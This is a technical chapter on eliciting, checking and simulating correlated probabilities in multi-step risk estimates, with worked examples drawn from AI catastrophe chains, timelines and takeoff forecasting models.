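Clemen and Reilly tested three of the questions on 58 business students, using monthly financial returns whose correlations they could calculate from 20 years of data. The students first practised on height and weight, then saw the distribution of each return separately, without a plot of the pairs. The researchers converted every answer to a correlation and measured how far it was from the one in the data. The last column, which isn't from their study, gives the error of someone who always answers zero.

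| Pair of returns | Correlation in the data | Average error, direct correlation | Average error, concordance | Average error, conditional quantile | Error from answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

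The three questions produced about equally accurate answers, with an overall average error near 0.25. The students' answers were far better than assuming independence for the two strongly related pairs, but worse for the weakly related one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, asking about dependence is worthwhile when there is an obvious shared cause, but less clearly so for every pair in a long chain. The students were not specialists, though, and only 14 had any experience in the securities industry.

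*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), a larger comparison, more firmly favoured the simplest question, which is to ask for the correlation directly. This was the most accurate of six methods tested in two experiments. People also found it easier than the alternatives, and their answers varied less and didn't contradict each other mathematically. Joint probabilities were the least accurate. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the methods that most often produced mathematically impossible answers, while concordance rarely did. Training in a method and experience with the quantities both helped somewhat. Werner and colleagues add that the participants were MBA students with basic statistical training, and that the pairs included height and weight as well as stocks and stock indices.

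These results are discouraging for chain estimates, which depend on conditional probabilities. But the experiments asked about pairs of quantities that vary across many people or months, and a correlation is a natural way to describe such observations. Nobody has observed the fourth and fifth steps of Carlsmith's argument varying together. An expert on those steps is more likely to have reasoned about what one would lead to or reveal, and can use that reasoning directly to answer a conditional question.

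Researchers also disagree about how well people can judge correlations. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 experiment by Gokhale and Press as showing that people with statistical training can estimate a correlation reasonably well from a plot of data, while Werner and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained statisticians find this difficult. Werner and colleagues also describe a comparison of five techniques, in which the most accurate was to ask experts how their estimate of one quantity would change if the other were higher. They conclude that statistical questions, such as asking for a correlation directly, seem easier to understand, or at least to learn, but that researchers have mostly tested them on simple examples.

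### Questions with several conditions

In a chain, the later questions have more than one condition. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested whether people can answer such questions. They asked nine graduate students with statistical training and five researchers about sulphur dioxide from power stations and fine particles in the air in Alabama. The participants received two large simulated data sets a week before the session. The first came from a model fitted to real measurements. For the second, the team changed the strengths of the correlations and made one negative.

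Each participant answered questions of one type about the first data set and of the other type about the second:

- The exceedance questions began with the cases in which emissions from one group of power stations were above their median, and asked in how many of these the particle level was above its median too. Each later question added another group of power stations, until all five were above their medians.
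- The correlation questions began with the rank correlation between the first group's emissions and the particle level. The later ones asked for the ratio of another group's correlation to the first.

The researchers converted both types of answer to conditional rank correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related once others are known. On the first data set, which made physical sense, the average error was 0.23 for the correlation questions and 0.43 for the exceedance questions. On the second, which didn't make physical sense, the average errors were 0.46 and 0.49. Only the 0.23 was clearly different from the rest, so the correlation questions had an advantage on the first data set and little or none on the second.

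The questions may not have caused even this difference, because different people answered each type on the same data set. The ranking also depends on how one summarises the results. Werner and colleagues report that the three most accurate participants gave correlations directly, but that the exceedance questions did better when they averaged performance by question type and model.

Errors tended to grow with the number of conditions, although the trend was statistically clear only for the exceedance questions on the first data set. This matters for a six-step chain, because its last probability has five conditions. The participants at least had data to look at, which someone judging a sixth step about AI does not have.

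### Check that the answers can all be true

An expert's answers limit one another. For two events, the Fréchet bounds on the joint probability become bounds on the conditional probability when we divide them by P(A):

max(0, (P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A)) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ min(1, P(B)/P(A))

If P(A) is 0.8 and P(B) is 0.4, P(B|A) has to be between 0.25 and 0.50. An expert who thinks that A makes B much more likely might well answer 0.6. But then the probability of A and B happening together would be 0.48, which is higher than P(B). The expert has to lower the answer, raise P(B) or lower P(A). At 0.50, B never happens without A, so even with the strongest positive dependence, conditioning on A raises the probability of B only from 0.40 to 0.50.

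This limit can catch a verbal scale by surprise. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method from 1983 for analysing operators' mistakes, converts a verbal judgement of dependence between errors into a number K and then calculates

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B))/(1 + K)

K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If the second error has a probability of 0.01 on its own, high dependence raises this to 0.505 and low dependence to about 0.06. The formula works well enough for rare errors, but it does not include P(A). With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, high dependence gives 0.70, which is impossible because the conditional probability cannot exceed 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Medium dependence gives 0.49, just below that limit. An analyst who uses this scale for the steps of an AI chain, which often have large probabilities, needs to check every result.

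The same bounds apply to probabilities that share a condition. Suppose an expert says that if automation is above its median, damage has a 0.67 probability of being above its median, and so does the number of AI systems that companies leave running unsupervised. If automation and the number of unsupervised systems are both above their medians, the probability that damage is too must then be at least (0.67 + 0.67 − 1)/0.67, or about 0.5. A Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.5 for every pair gives 0.75. The expert could answer 0.9 without violating the bounds, but that copula couldn't represent it.

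Correlations limit each other too. If r₁₂ and r₁₃ are the correlations of one score with two others, the correlation between those two has to lie in the range

r₁₂r₁₃ ± √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²))

If the first two correlations are both 0.9, this is 0.81 ± 0.19, so the third must be at least 0.62. Two scores that each nearly match a third must also be related to each other. The limits are much looser for moderate correlations. If the first two are both 0.5, the third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

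Checking every group of three scores isn't enough for a longer chain. Four scores can't all have correlation −0.4 with one another, although any three can. The full test is that the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs, must have no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted combination of the scores, with the squared weights adding up to 1, and a variance can't be negative. Most statistical software can calculate eigenvalues.

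An expert can fail the test without making a large mistake. Clemen and Reilly moved the four nonzero correlations in their airline example up or down by 0.25, which was about the average error in their student experiment, and 5 of the 81 resulting matrices were impossible.

### Repair an inconsistent matrix

Suppose an expert gives correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three steps. The smallest eigenvalue is −0.13, so the answers can't all be true. There are several ways to get a valid matrix:

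- Multiply all the correlations by the same number. Here 0.88 is small enough.
- Replace the negative eigenvalue with zero, rebuild the matrix, and rescale it so that each score again has a correlation of 1 with itself.
- Search for the valid matrix with the smallest sum of squared changes.
- Keep the correlations that the expert is surest of and change only the others.

The last column of the table shows the probability that all three steps happen if each has a probability of 0.5.

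| Repair | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 and 3 | Steps 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Replace the negative eigenvalue | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Smallest squared changes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Keep the first two | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The first three repairs give similar totals because they spread the change over all three answers, while the fourth gives a noticeably higher total. The right repair can't be chosen automatically, because it depends on which of the answers the expert trusts least. Automatic repair is reasonable for small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, but a change of 0.3 should go back to the expert. Werner and colleagues make the related point that confidence in the final assessment depends on whether the expert agrees with the adjustment.

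A matrix that only just passes can also be a problem. In the last three rows of the table, the smallest eigenvalue is zero or very close to it, so any two of the scores almost completely determine the third. Clemen and Reilly warn that conditional distributions from such a matrix can look deceptively narrow. If the expert would still be quite unsure about the third step after learning the other two scores, the correlations are too strong.

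### Add one quantity at a time

An analyst can avoid impossible matrices by asking the questions in a different way. After getting r₁₂ and r₁₃, the analyst asks how strongly the second and third scores are related once the first is known. This is a partial correlation, p, and the ordinary correlation follows from it:

r₂₃ = r₁₂r₁₃ + p√((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²))

Any partial correlation p from −1 to 1 gives a valid correlation matrix. If the first two correlations are both 0.9, the third is 0.81 when p is zero, and no allowed value of p can make it 0.3. A vine copula is built the same way, with one pair copula for each of these links.

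Few experts could state a partial correlation. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, asks for medians instead. The expert first gives a distribution for each quantity separately. The analyst then introduces hypothetical results one by one, and after each one the expert gives new medians for the remaining quantities. The method builds a canonical vine, a type of vine in which each new result is added to the earlier ones, so the expert never has to forget a result after imagining it.

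For the AI example, the session could go as follows:

1. The analyst says that automation has turned out to be at its 90th percentile. The expert moves the medians for damage and for the number of unsupervised systems to the 74th percentiles of their original distributions. Under a Gaussian copula, both correlations with automation are 0.5.
2. The analyst adds that the number of unsupervised systems has also turned out to be at its 90th percentile, and asks for a new median for damage.
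3. If the expert leaves it at the 74th percentile, p is zero, which means that automation explains the whole link between the other two. If the expert moves it to the 80th, p is about 0.33 and the correlation between damage and unsupervised systems is 0.5.

In the third stage, answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles correspond to values of p between −1 and 1. The analyst can tell the expert this range, or calculate it afterwards and ask again if the answer falls outside it.

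If new results stop changing the expert's medians, or time runs out, the analyst can stop and treat the remaining links as independent. Hosack calls this truncating the vine. It saves a lot of work, since six quantities have 15 links, but stopping for lack of time is riskier than stopping because the medians have settled. Sequential questions guarantee that the answers are possible but not that they are accurate, since an expert who adjusts too little after each new result will still understate the dependence.

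### Score the answers

Someone who makes good ordinary forecasts may still judge dependence poorly. In the Alabama study, participants also gave ranges for quantities that the researchers already knew. Expert F had the best calibration score on those ranges, 0.71, while nobody else scored above 0.04. But Morales-Nápoles and colleagues report that this expert's answers about dependence were among the two furthest from the truth.

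They measured this with the Hellinger distance between the true correlation matrix and the one implied by the expert's answers. It is 0 if the two are identical, and its maximum is 1. For two quantities with a true correlation a and an expert's estimate b, it is

H = √(1 − ((1 − a²)(1 − b²))^(1/4) / √(1 − ((a + b)/2)²))

The dependence calibration score is 1 − H, where H is the Hellinger distance between the joint distribution implied by the expert's correlation and the true one. If the true correlation is 0.5, an expert who says 0.2 scores 0.87 and one who says 0.8 scores 0.77. Both are off by 0.3, but the second error lowers the score more because a correlation of 0.8 treats more of the possible outcomes as unlikely.

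The score requires a known correlation, so the analyst has to include test questions about quantities that have data. For AI, these could be about how often models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. It is unknown whether skill at such questions carries over to questions about the steps of a catastrophe.

Scoring the forecasts themselves takes a long time. Suppose two quantities fall on the same side of their medians with probability 0.67. One expert gives that figure, and another says 0.50 because they think the quantities are independent. Each pair that falls on the same side favours the first expert by 4 to 3, and each pair that doesn't favours the second by 3 to 2. It would typically take about 50 separate pairs for the results to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition happens, so forecasts of Carlsmith's fifth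 step, given the first four, would remain unscored in most of the futures he considers.

### Pool the answers of several experts

Averaging judgements of correlation usually makes them more accurate. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found this when they averaged several experts or several methods from one expert, though each addition helped less than the one before. Werner and colleagues report that averaging only the best performers in that study reduced the error considerably further. They describe a later study of rainfall in which a combination of experts' judgements, weighted by the dependence calibration score, outperformed the individual experts.

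An average of valid correlation matrices is always valid, so the analyst doesn't have to repair it. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step separately is riskier, because it leaves out the dependence between their estimates. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.8, another gives each 0.2, and both consider the steps independent. Averaging step by step and then multiplying gives a total of 0.25, but the average of the two experts' totals is 0.34. The analyst should therefore calculate each expert's total before averaging.

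Some theorists object that a pooled estimate should keep the steps independent when every expert agrees they are. Werner and colleagues question this requirement unless the independence has a structural reason, such as a missing arrow in a Bayesian network that the experts have agreed on. Even then, uncertainty about which expert is right makes the steps dependent.

Language models can also supply conditional probabilities, as one did for most of Murray and colleagues' cyberattack networks. An analyst can ask a model the same question in many wordings and orders, so the coherence checks take little effort. But one model's answers probably share many of their errors, even when it is told to answer as different experts, so averaging them should help less than averaging the answers of people who reason separately.

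### A short interview protocol

The interview should start with reasons, since an early number can shape the reasons that come after it. *Reasons for Confidence* makes a similar argument about general-knowledge questions: *Reasons for Confidence* proposes that writing down the evidence before choosing an answer should make people less selective in how they use it. An interview about two steps could follow this order:

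1. Agree on exactly what would count as each step happening, and get a probability for each one separately.
2. Ask, "What could make both of these happen, or stop both?" Write down every shared cause, including ways in which the expert's own view of AI could be wrong.
3. Ask, "How could the first make the second less likely?" The expert may have thought only of reasons for positive dependence. New laws after an accident are an example of the opposite.
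4. Ask whether the first step would make the second more likely, less likely or neither, without a number.
5. Ask, "You learn that the first step has happened. What else do you now believe about the world, and how likely is the second step?" Then ask the same question for the case where the first step hasn't happened.
6. Check that the two answers average to the second step's separate probability, and that they are within the possible range. If they aren't, show the expert the conflict and let them choose which number to change.
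7. Ask about the same link in another way, such as a direct correlation or the verbal scale, and convert the answer. If the two results differ widely, return to the reasons before averaging them.
8. Show the expert what the answer implies. For example, "In 100 futures like this, both steps happen in 34 and neither happens in 34. Does that look right?" A set of simulated cases may work better still. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found that people ignored the correlation between investments when they read a list of probabilities but took it into account when they sampled the outcomes themselves.
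9. For a third step, keep the first two in place and ask what the new information adds. Record the reasons and a plausible range alongside each answer.

If the expert can explain the link but can't put a number on it, the analyst can still use the direction from the fourth question to narrow the Fréchet bounds.

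## Draw correlated samples in a simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain quantity. Together, the results approximate the distribution of the outcome. The draws need to reflect any correlations that experts have supplied, because a simulation includes only the dependence built into it.

A programmer can easily leave out dependence by accident. Suppose a program for the running example draws whether the problem is hard or easy, then draws each of the four steps with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the result. All four steps happen in about 20.6% of runs, which is correct. But if each step has its own function, and each function draws hard or easy separately, all four happen in only 6.25% of runs. Each step still happens half the time, so checking the steps one by one won't reveal the mistake.

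The same thing happens when the step probabilities are themselves uncertain. If the computer draws each probability separately from its own range, the average total is the product of the average probabilities, so the simulation adds only the spread around that average. That spread can mislead too. Cincotta, Goodwin and Griesbach (2025), in *Generating Full Monte Carlo S-Curves Without External Software*, warn that in cost estimates, separately drawn high and low costs tend to cancel out, which makes the total look too certain.

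If the forecaster can name the shared cause, the simplest remedy is to draw it once per run and use that draw for every step. If the forecaster has only distributions and correlations, they can use one of two standard algorithms.

### The normal-to-anything method

The normal-to-anything method, or NORTA, draws correlated values from a bell curve and converts them to the distributions the forecaster wants. In effect, it draws samples from a Gaussian copula:

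1. Put the target correlations in a matrix S and find its Cholesky factor, a matrix L with zeros above the diagonal such that LLᵀ = S.
2. Draw an independent standard normal value Z for each quantity.
3. Use the rows of L as weights to combine the Z values into correlated normal values X.
4. Convert each X to a percentile, Φ(X), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
5. Find the value at that percentile of the quantity's own distribution.

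Cincotta and colleagues work through a case with three quantities. The correlations are 0.5 between the first and second, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third. The Cholesky factor gives

X₁ = Z₁

X₂ = 0.5 Z₁ + 0.866 Z₂

X₃ = 0.3 Z₁ + 0.289 Z₂ + 0.909 Z₃

The squared weights in each line add up to 1, so each X is still a standard normal value. The correlation between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching weights, so X₂ and X₃ have correlation 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.866 × 0.289 = 0.40. The factorisation fails if S has a negative eigenvalue, so this stage also catches sets of correlations that can't all hold at once.

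We can use these weights to draw the probabilities of three steps. Suppose the first is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8 and the second is uniform between 0.1 and 0.5. The third leans towards high values, with a chance of p² of being at or below p. One run might go as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal draw, Z | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Correlated normal value, X | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
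| Percentile, Φ(X) | 0.841 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Step probability | 0.737 | 0.311 | 0.795 |

The total for this run is 0.737 × 0.311 × 0.795, or about 0.18. With separate draws, step 2 would have been at the 31st percentile of its range, but the high draw for step 1 moved it up to the 53rd. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV(RAND()) makes the independent draws and NORM.S.DIST converts the correlated values to percentiles.

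The last stage changes the values but not their order, so it preserves rank correlation but generally changes linear correlation, which is calculated from the values themselves. Cincotta and colleagues use the target correlation directly for the normal draws and describe the method as preserving linear correlation, but this is exactly true only if the final distributions are also normal. In Cario and Nelson's fuller 1997 version, the analyst first solves for the correlation between the normal draws that will produce the desired linear correlation between the final values.

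### The Iman–Conover method

Iman and Conover published a method in 1982 that works the other way round. The computer draws each quantity separately, then rearranges the draws so that they have the right correlation. aggregate's *Working With Samples*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes the procedure in detail. In outline:

1. Draw n values of each quantity separately.
2. Make a column of n normal scores, Φ⁻¹(i/(n + 1)) for i from 1 to n, and scale it to a standard deviation of 1. Copy the column once for each quantity and shuffle the copies.
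3. Call these columns M. Calculate the reference sample T = MF⁻¹C, where F and C are the Cholesky factors, written with zeros below the diagonal, of the correlation matrix of M and the target matrix. Multiplying by F⁻¹ removes any correlation left by the shuffle, and multiplying by C adds the target.
4. Reorder each column of draws so that its ranks match the ranks in the same column of T.

Suppose two step probabilities each take the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target correlation is 0.8. The five scores are −1.44, −0.64, 0, 0.64 and 1.44. We leave the first column of scores in order and shuffle the second. The shuffle in the table happens to have exactly zero correlation with the first column, so there is no correlation to remove, and the reference value is 0.8 times the first score plus 0.6 times the second.

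| First probability | First score | Shuffled second score | Reference value | Rank | Second probability after reordering | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.44 | 0.64 | −0.77 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 | −1.44 | −1.38 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | −0.64 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The second reference value in the table is the lowest, so the second row gets the lowest probability, 0.1. The first row gets 0.3, and so on. The rank correlation between the two probabilities is now 0.8, and their average product is 0.314. Separate draws would give an average product of 0.25 in the long run, which is the average across all 25 possible pairings. The average product would be 0.33 if the two columns were in the same order and 0.17 if they were in opposite orders.

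These figures fit the covariance formula for dependence between estimates. Each column has a variance of 0.08, so the average product is 0.25 + 0.08r, where r is the correlation between the columns. Correlation can therefore raise the average product by at most 0.08.

The Iman–Conover method reorders the draws without changing their values, so each quantity keeps exactly the same distribution. This is useful when the draws come from another program and the forecaster has no formula for their distribution. NORTA requires a way to find the value at any percentile, but it can produce one run at a time, while the Iman–Conover method needs the whole batch before it can start.

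With normal scores, both methods give roughly a Gaussian copula. The Iman–Conover method can use other scores, and aggregate compares samples of 1,000 pairs made with normal, exponential and uniform scores. Each variable has the same distribution in all three samples, and the correlation is always about 0.64, but the pairs cluster in different places. This difference wouldn't affect the average product of two uncertain probabilities, which depends only on their averages and covariance. It could affect the average product of three or more, or the chance that the total exceeds some level.

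### Check the draws before using the results

After drawing the samples, the forecaster should calculate their actual correlations. In the five-value example, a different shuffle of the second column (−0.64, 1.44, 0, −1.44, 0.64) also has no correlation with the first. The reference sample again has a correlation of exactly 0.8, but its ranks are now 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, so the reordered probabilities have a rank correlation of only 0.6 and the average product falls to 0.298. Misses this large result from tiny samples and shrink as the number of draws grows.

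More draws won't remove the difference between rank and linear correlation. The worked example in aggregate has 20 draws from each of four skewed distributions. For two of the pairs, the results were:

| Pair | Target | Rank correlation of the draws | Linear correlation of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| First and third | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The documentation describes the rank correlations as exactly equal to the target, but the ranks it prints give 0.79 and 0.39. A small shortfall is normal, because a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.8 has a rank correlation of 0.79. The linear correlations are much further from the target, partly because a few large values strongly influence them. A forecaster who reports "a correlation of 0.4" should therefore say whether it is for the normal draws, the ranks or the final values.

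A programmer can also easily include the dependence twice. After drawing correlated step probabilities, a program may draw whether each step happens. Those second draws should be independent of each other unless the steps share another cause. In the five-value example, independent draws make both steps happen in 31.4% of runs. If the programmer also uses the correlation method to join the events, with a ρ of 0.5, the figure rises to about 36%.

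A simulation of yes-or-no outcomes needs about 100/p runs to estimate a small probability p with a standard error of a tenth of its value, so rare combinations need many runs. If four steps at 0.1 are joined by a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.5, the probability that all four happen is 0.0091, and estimating it that precisely takes about 11,000 runs. In 5,000 runs of two quantities with the same ρ, both will be in their top 1% only six or seven times on average, and it could easily happen three times or ten. Multiplying the step probabilities within each run, instead of drawing whether each step happens, removes some of the noise. In the five-value example, it gives the same precision with about a third as many runs.

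### Two refinements from cost estimating

In *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, Henke (2021) explains that the Iman–Conover method misses its target correlation because the starting shuffle limits which orders the method can reach. With ten values in each column, the second column can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but from one starting shuffle the method produced only 45 different correlations as the target went from −1 to 1.

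To bring the linear correlation closer to the target, Henke feeds the reordered columns back in as a new starting point and repeats until the order stops changing. In a four-value example with a target of −0.2225, the first pass gave a linear correlation of −0.175 and the second gave −0.266. The error fell only from 0.048 to 0.044, but larger samples improved more. With two columns, repeating brought the linear correlation closer to the target whenever it changed anything. With 16 columns, the overall error fell, though the correlations of some pairs moved further from their targets.

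For highly skewed inputs, however, repeating the method usually made the rank correlation worse, so repetition could do more harm than good when the forecaster's target is a rank correlation. Henke concludes that one pass is probably more than adequate because the target is usually so uncertain. This seems right for AI risk, where a sampling error of 0.01 is much smaller than the errors in people's judgements of correlation.

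Cincotta and colleagues wanted a method that works inside a single spreadsheet file, without commercial software. Their version of NORTA needs only one custom function. They compared it with the rank-based method in Crystal Ball, a commercial spreadsheet add-in, using 5,000 replications in each test. NORTA was generally faster, and it was generally more accurate when the columns of the target matrix were linearly independent, meaning that none was a combination of the others. Crystal Ball did better when the columns were linearly dependent.

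The one test with real data was an exception, because NORTA did better even though the matrix was linearly dependent. Crystal Ball had labelled the matrix inconsistent and changed it before drawing samples. Cincotta and colleagues say that NORTA reproduced the original matrix faithfully. This is possible if the matrix had an eigenvalue of zero, which their version of the Cholesky factorisation can handle, but not if it had a clearly negative eigenvalue, because no set of draws can reproduce such a matrix.

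They also suggest that their method may handle extreme costs better than Crystal Ball. The comparison doesn't show this, because it measured only running time and the distance between the target and achieved correlation matrices. Like the Gaussian copula, NORTA lacks tail dependence, which is a weakness if several costs could run far over budget for the same reason. The team plans to add other copulas.

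### Sampling in AI forecasts

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI, is a clear example of correlated sampling. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will first have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models starts from the date when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that score and a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made feedback.

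The forecasters gave each gap a median length and an 80% interval, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland and Jurkovic sample the gap lengths with positive correlation because the capabilities are probably difficult for related reasons. Their method, described in a footnote, is NORTA. They draw from a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation coefficient of 0.7, convert the draws to percentiles, and look up each gap's length at its percentile.

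The coefficient is the correlation between the normal draws, and it gives a rank correlation of 0.68 between gaps. The linear correlation between the gaps' lengths in months is lower because the distributions are very skewed. For example, Lifland's 80% intervals are 0.5 to 18 months for engineering complexity and 0.8 to 45 months for feedback. With the model's lognormal distributions, the linear correlation between these two gaps is about 0.45. Raising it to 0.7 would require a correlation of about 0.86 between the normal draws.

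The assumption still matters. Six of the seven gaps have lognormal distributions. With a coefficient of 0.7, the chance that all six are longer than their medians is 22%, compared with 1.6% if they were drawn independently. The model therefore often produces long delays at every stage or quick progress at every stage.

Lifland and Jurkovic give a sensible reason to expect a positive correlation, but it doesn't determine the size, and 0.7 is unlikely to suit every pair of gaps equally well. They expect the parallel-projects gap to be short because the skills overlap with those for earlier gaps, whereas they base the cost-and-speed estimate on trends in the price of running AI systems. Some gaps may even be negatively correlated. Each gap starts where the previous one ends, so if handling a large codebase takes unusually long, developers may solve part of the feedback problem along the way.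 Lifland reasons like this when he assumes that earlier work will have closed 50–90% of the feedback gap. A better model might use a high correlation for gaps that share an obstacle and a lower or negative one where progress on one gap shortens the next.

A simulation can also include dependence by letting one quantity set the probability of another. At the start of each run, the original model used a fixed probability to draw whether growth in AI systems' time horizons would accelerate. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. In May 2025, Lifland replaced the fixed probability with one that rises with the time horizon, because he thinks the case for acceleration is stronger at longer horizons. This moved the median five months later in a simpler model that extrapolates time horizons, and one month earlier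 in the model with gaps. Each figure came from 5,000 runs, which he says leaves the medians imprecise by a month or two, so the one-month change could be noise. Using the same random draws before and after a change removes much of this noise from the comparison.

The successor to these models, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, mostly because it models the automation of AI research differently. It can represent uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulations that use different parameter settings, but that description doesn't establish whether the model draws parameters jointly or separately.

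The same question arises for the takeoff model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which estimates how quickly AI could transform the economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch coded the model and ran its simulations. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which presents results from the model, describes the parameters as sampled "according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". Those beliefs could include correlations between parameters or only a separate range for each, so the reported 74% probability of a slow takeoff can't be used as evidence about either sampling method.

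Anyone with the sampled inputs can check whether the model draws its parameters separately by calculating the rank correlation between each pair. If it does, about 95% of these correlations should be within 0.03 of zero with 5,000 draws. Larger correlations across many pairs would show that the model draws the parameters jointly, or that some of them depend on others.

The difference could matter for forecasts of a fast takeoff. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI systems can keep accelerating their own progress just by getting better at choosing research directions and experiments, a skill called research taste. This happens if their taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

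As a simplified example, suppose the logarithms of the two rates have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the mean for research taste is one standard deviation below the mean for difficulty. If we draw the rates independently, the rate for taste is higher in 24% of runs. This falls to 16% with a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 28% with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation could be positive if systems with better taste use up the easy ideas sooner, or negative if some fields reward research more, so that taste improves quickly and ideas stay easy to find. If forecasters publish the correlation matrix alongside the parameter ranges, readers can see which of these assumptions the result depends on.

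## Measure how far the total moves

The same correlation between steps can multiply one chain's total by more than twenty and barely change another's. The increases for dependence between events apply only to chains of marginal probabilities, because conditional probabilities already include that dependence.

### Dependence between events

Suppose every step has a marginal probability of 0.5 and a one-factor Gaussian copula joins the steps. As before, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores.

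| ρ | Two steps | Four steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.126 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When ρ is 0.5, the total for n steps is exactly 1/(n + 1). Dependence then raises the total by a third for two steps and makes it 3.2 times as high for four steps and 9 times as high for six.

In a long chain, even a weak correlation changes the total a lot. With six steps, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.25 multiplies the total by 4.3. A forecaster who can't decide between weak and strong dependence is therefore much better off guessing the middle than assuming independence. If the true ρ is 0.25 or 0.75, a guess of 0.5 gets the six-step total wrong by a factor of about two. Assuming independence makes the total 4 times too low if ρ is 0.25 and 16 times too low if it is 0.75.

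The effect also depends on how likely the steps are. In the next table, six steps share a factor with two equally likely states, and the state moves every step's probability up or down by 0.09.

| Step probability in the two states | Average | Product of the averages | Total | Increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.612 | × 1.15 | × 1.7 |
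| 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0235 | × 1.5 | × 32 |
| 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000235 | × 23.5 | × 100,000 |

In the top and bottom rows, any two steps have a correlation of 0.09. The increases differ because 0.09 is a tenth of 0.9 but nine tenths of 0.1, and proportional changes are what count when probabilities multiply. If the factor raises or lowers every probability by a share c of its average, the six-step total is

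1 + 15c² + 15c⁴ + c⁶

times the product of the averages. The first 15 is the number of pairs among six steps. For small c, the c² term accounts for almost all of the increase.

The order is reversed in absolute terms, with the total for the likely steps rising by eight percentage points and the total for the unlikely ones by about 2 in 100,000. The factor of 23.5 is useful for comparing two tiny risks, but the eight points matter more when deciding whether an outcome is more likely than not.

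The last column divides the Fréchet upper limit, which is the smallest step probability, by the product of the step probabilities. This takes a few seconds and sometimes shows that dependence can't raise the estimate much. If six steps each have a probability of 0.9, shared causes can raise the estimate from 0.53 to at most 0.9, which is less than double.

For a more typical mix, suppose the marginal probabilities are 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95. Their product is 0.051, and a ρ of 0.5 raises the total to 0.19, nearly four times as much. Dependence can raise the total by at most a factor of 7.8. Carlsmith's chain uses the same six numbers, but as conditional probabilities, so 0.19 isn't a corrected version of his estimate.

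### Dependence between estimates

Errors in the estimates usually move the total less. To see how much, let m₁ and m₂ be the average values of two uncertain step probabilities, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors, so that p₁ = m₁ + e₁ and p₂ = m₂ + e₂. Multiplying gives

p₁p₂ = m₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂

Each error averages zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we take the average. The average of e₁e₂ is the covariance, which equals the correlation r times the two standard deviations:

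E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] E[p₂] + r s₁ s₂

Dividing by m₁m₂ shows that the pair's correlation multiplies the total by 1 + r × (s₁/m₁) × (s₂/m₂). If each standard deviation is a fifth of its mean and r is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.02.

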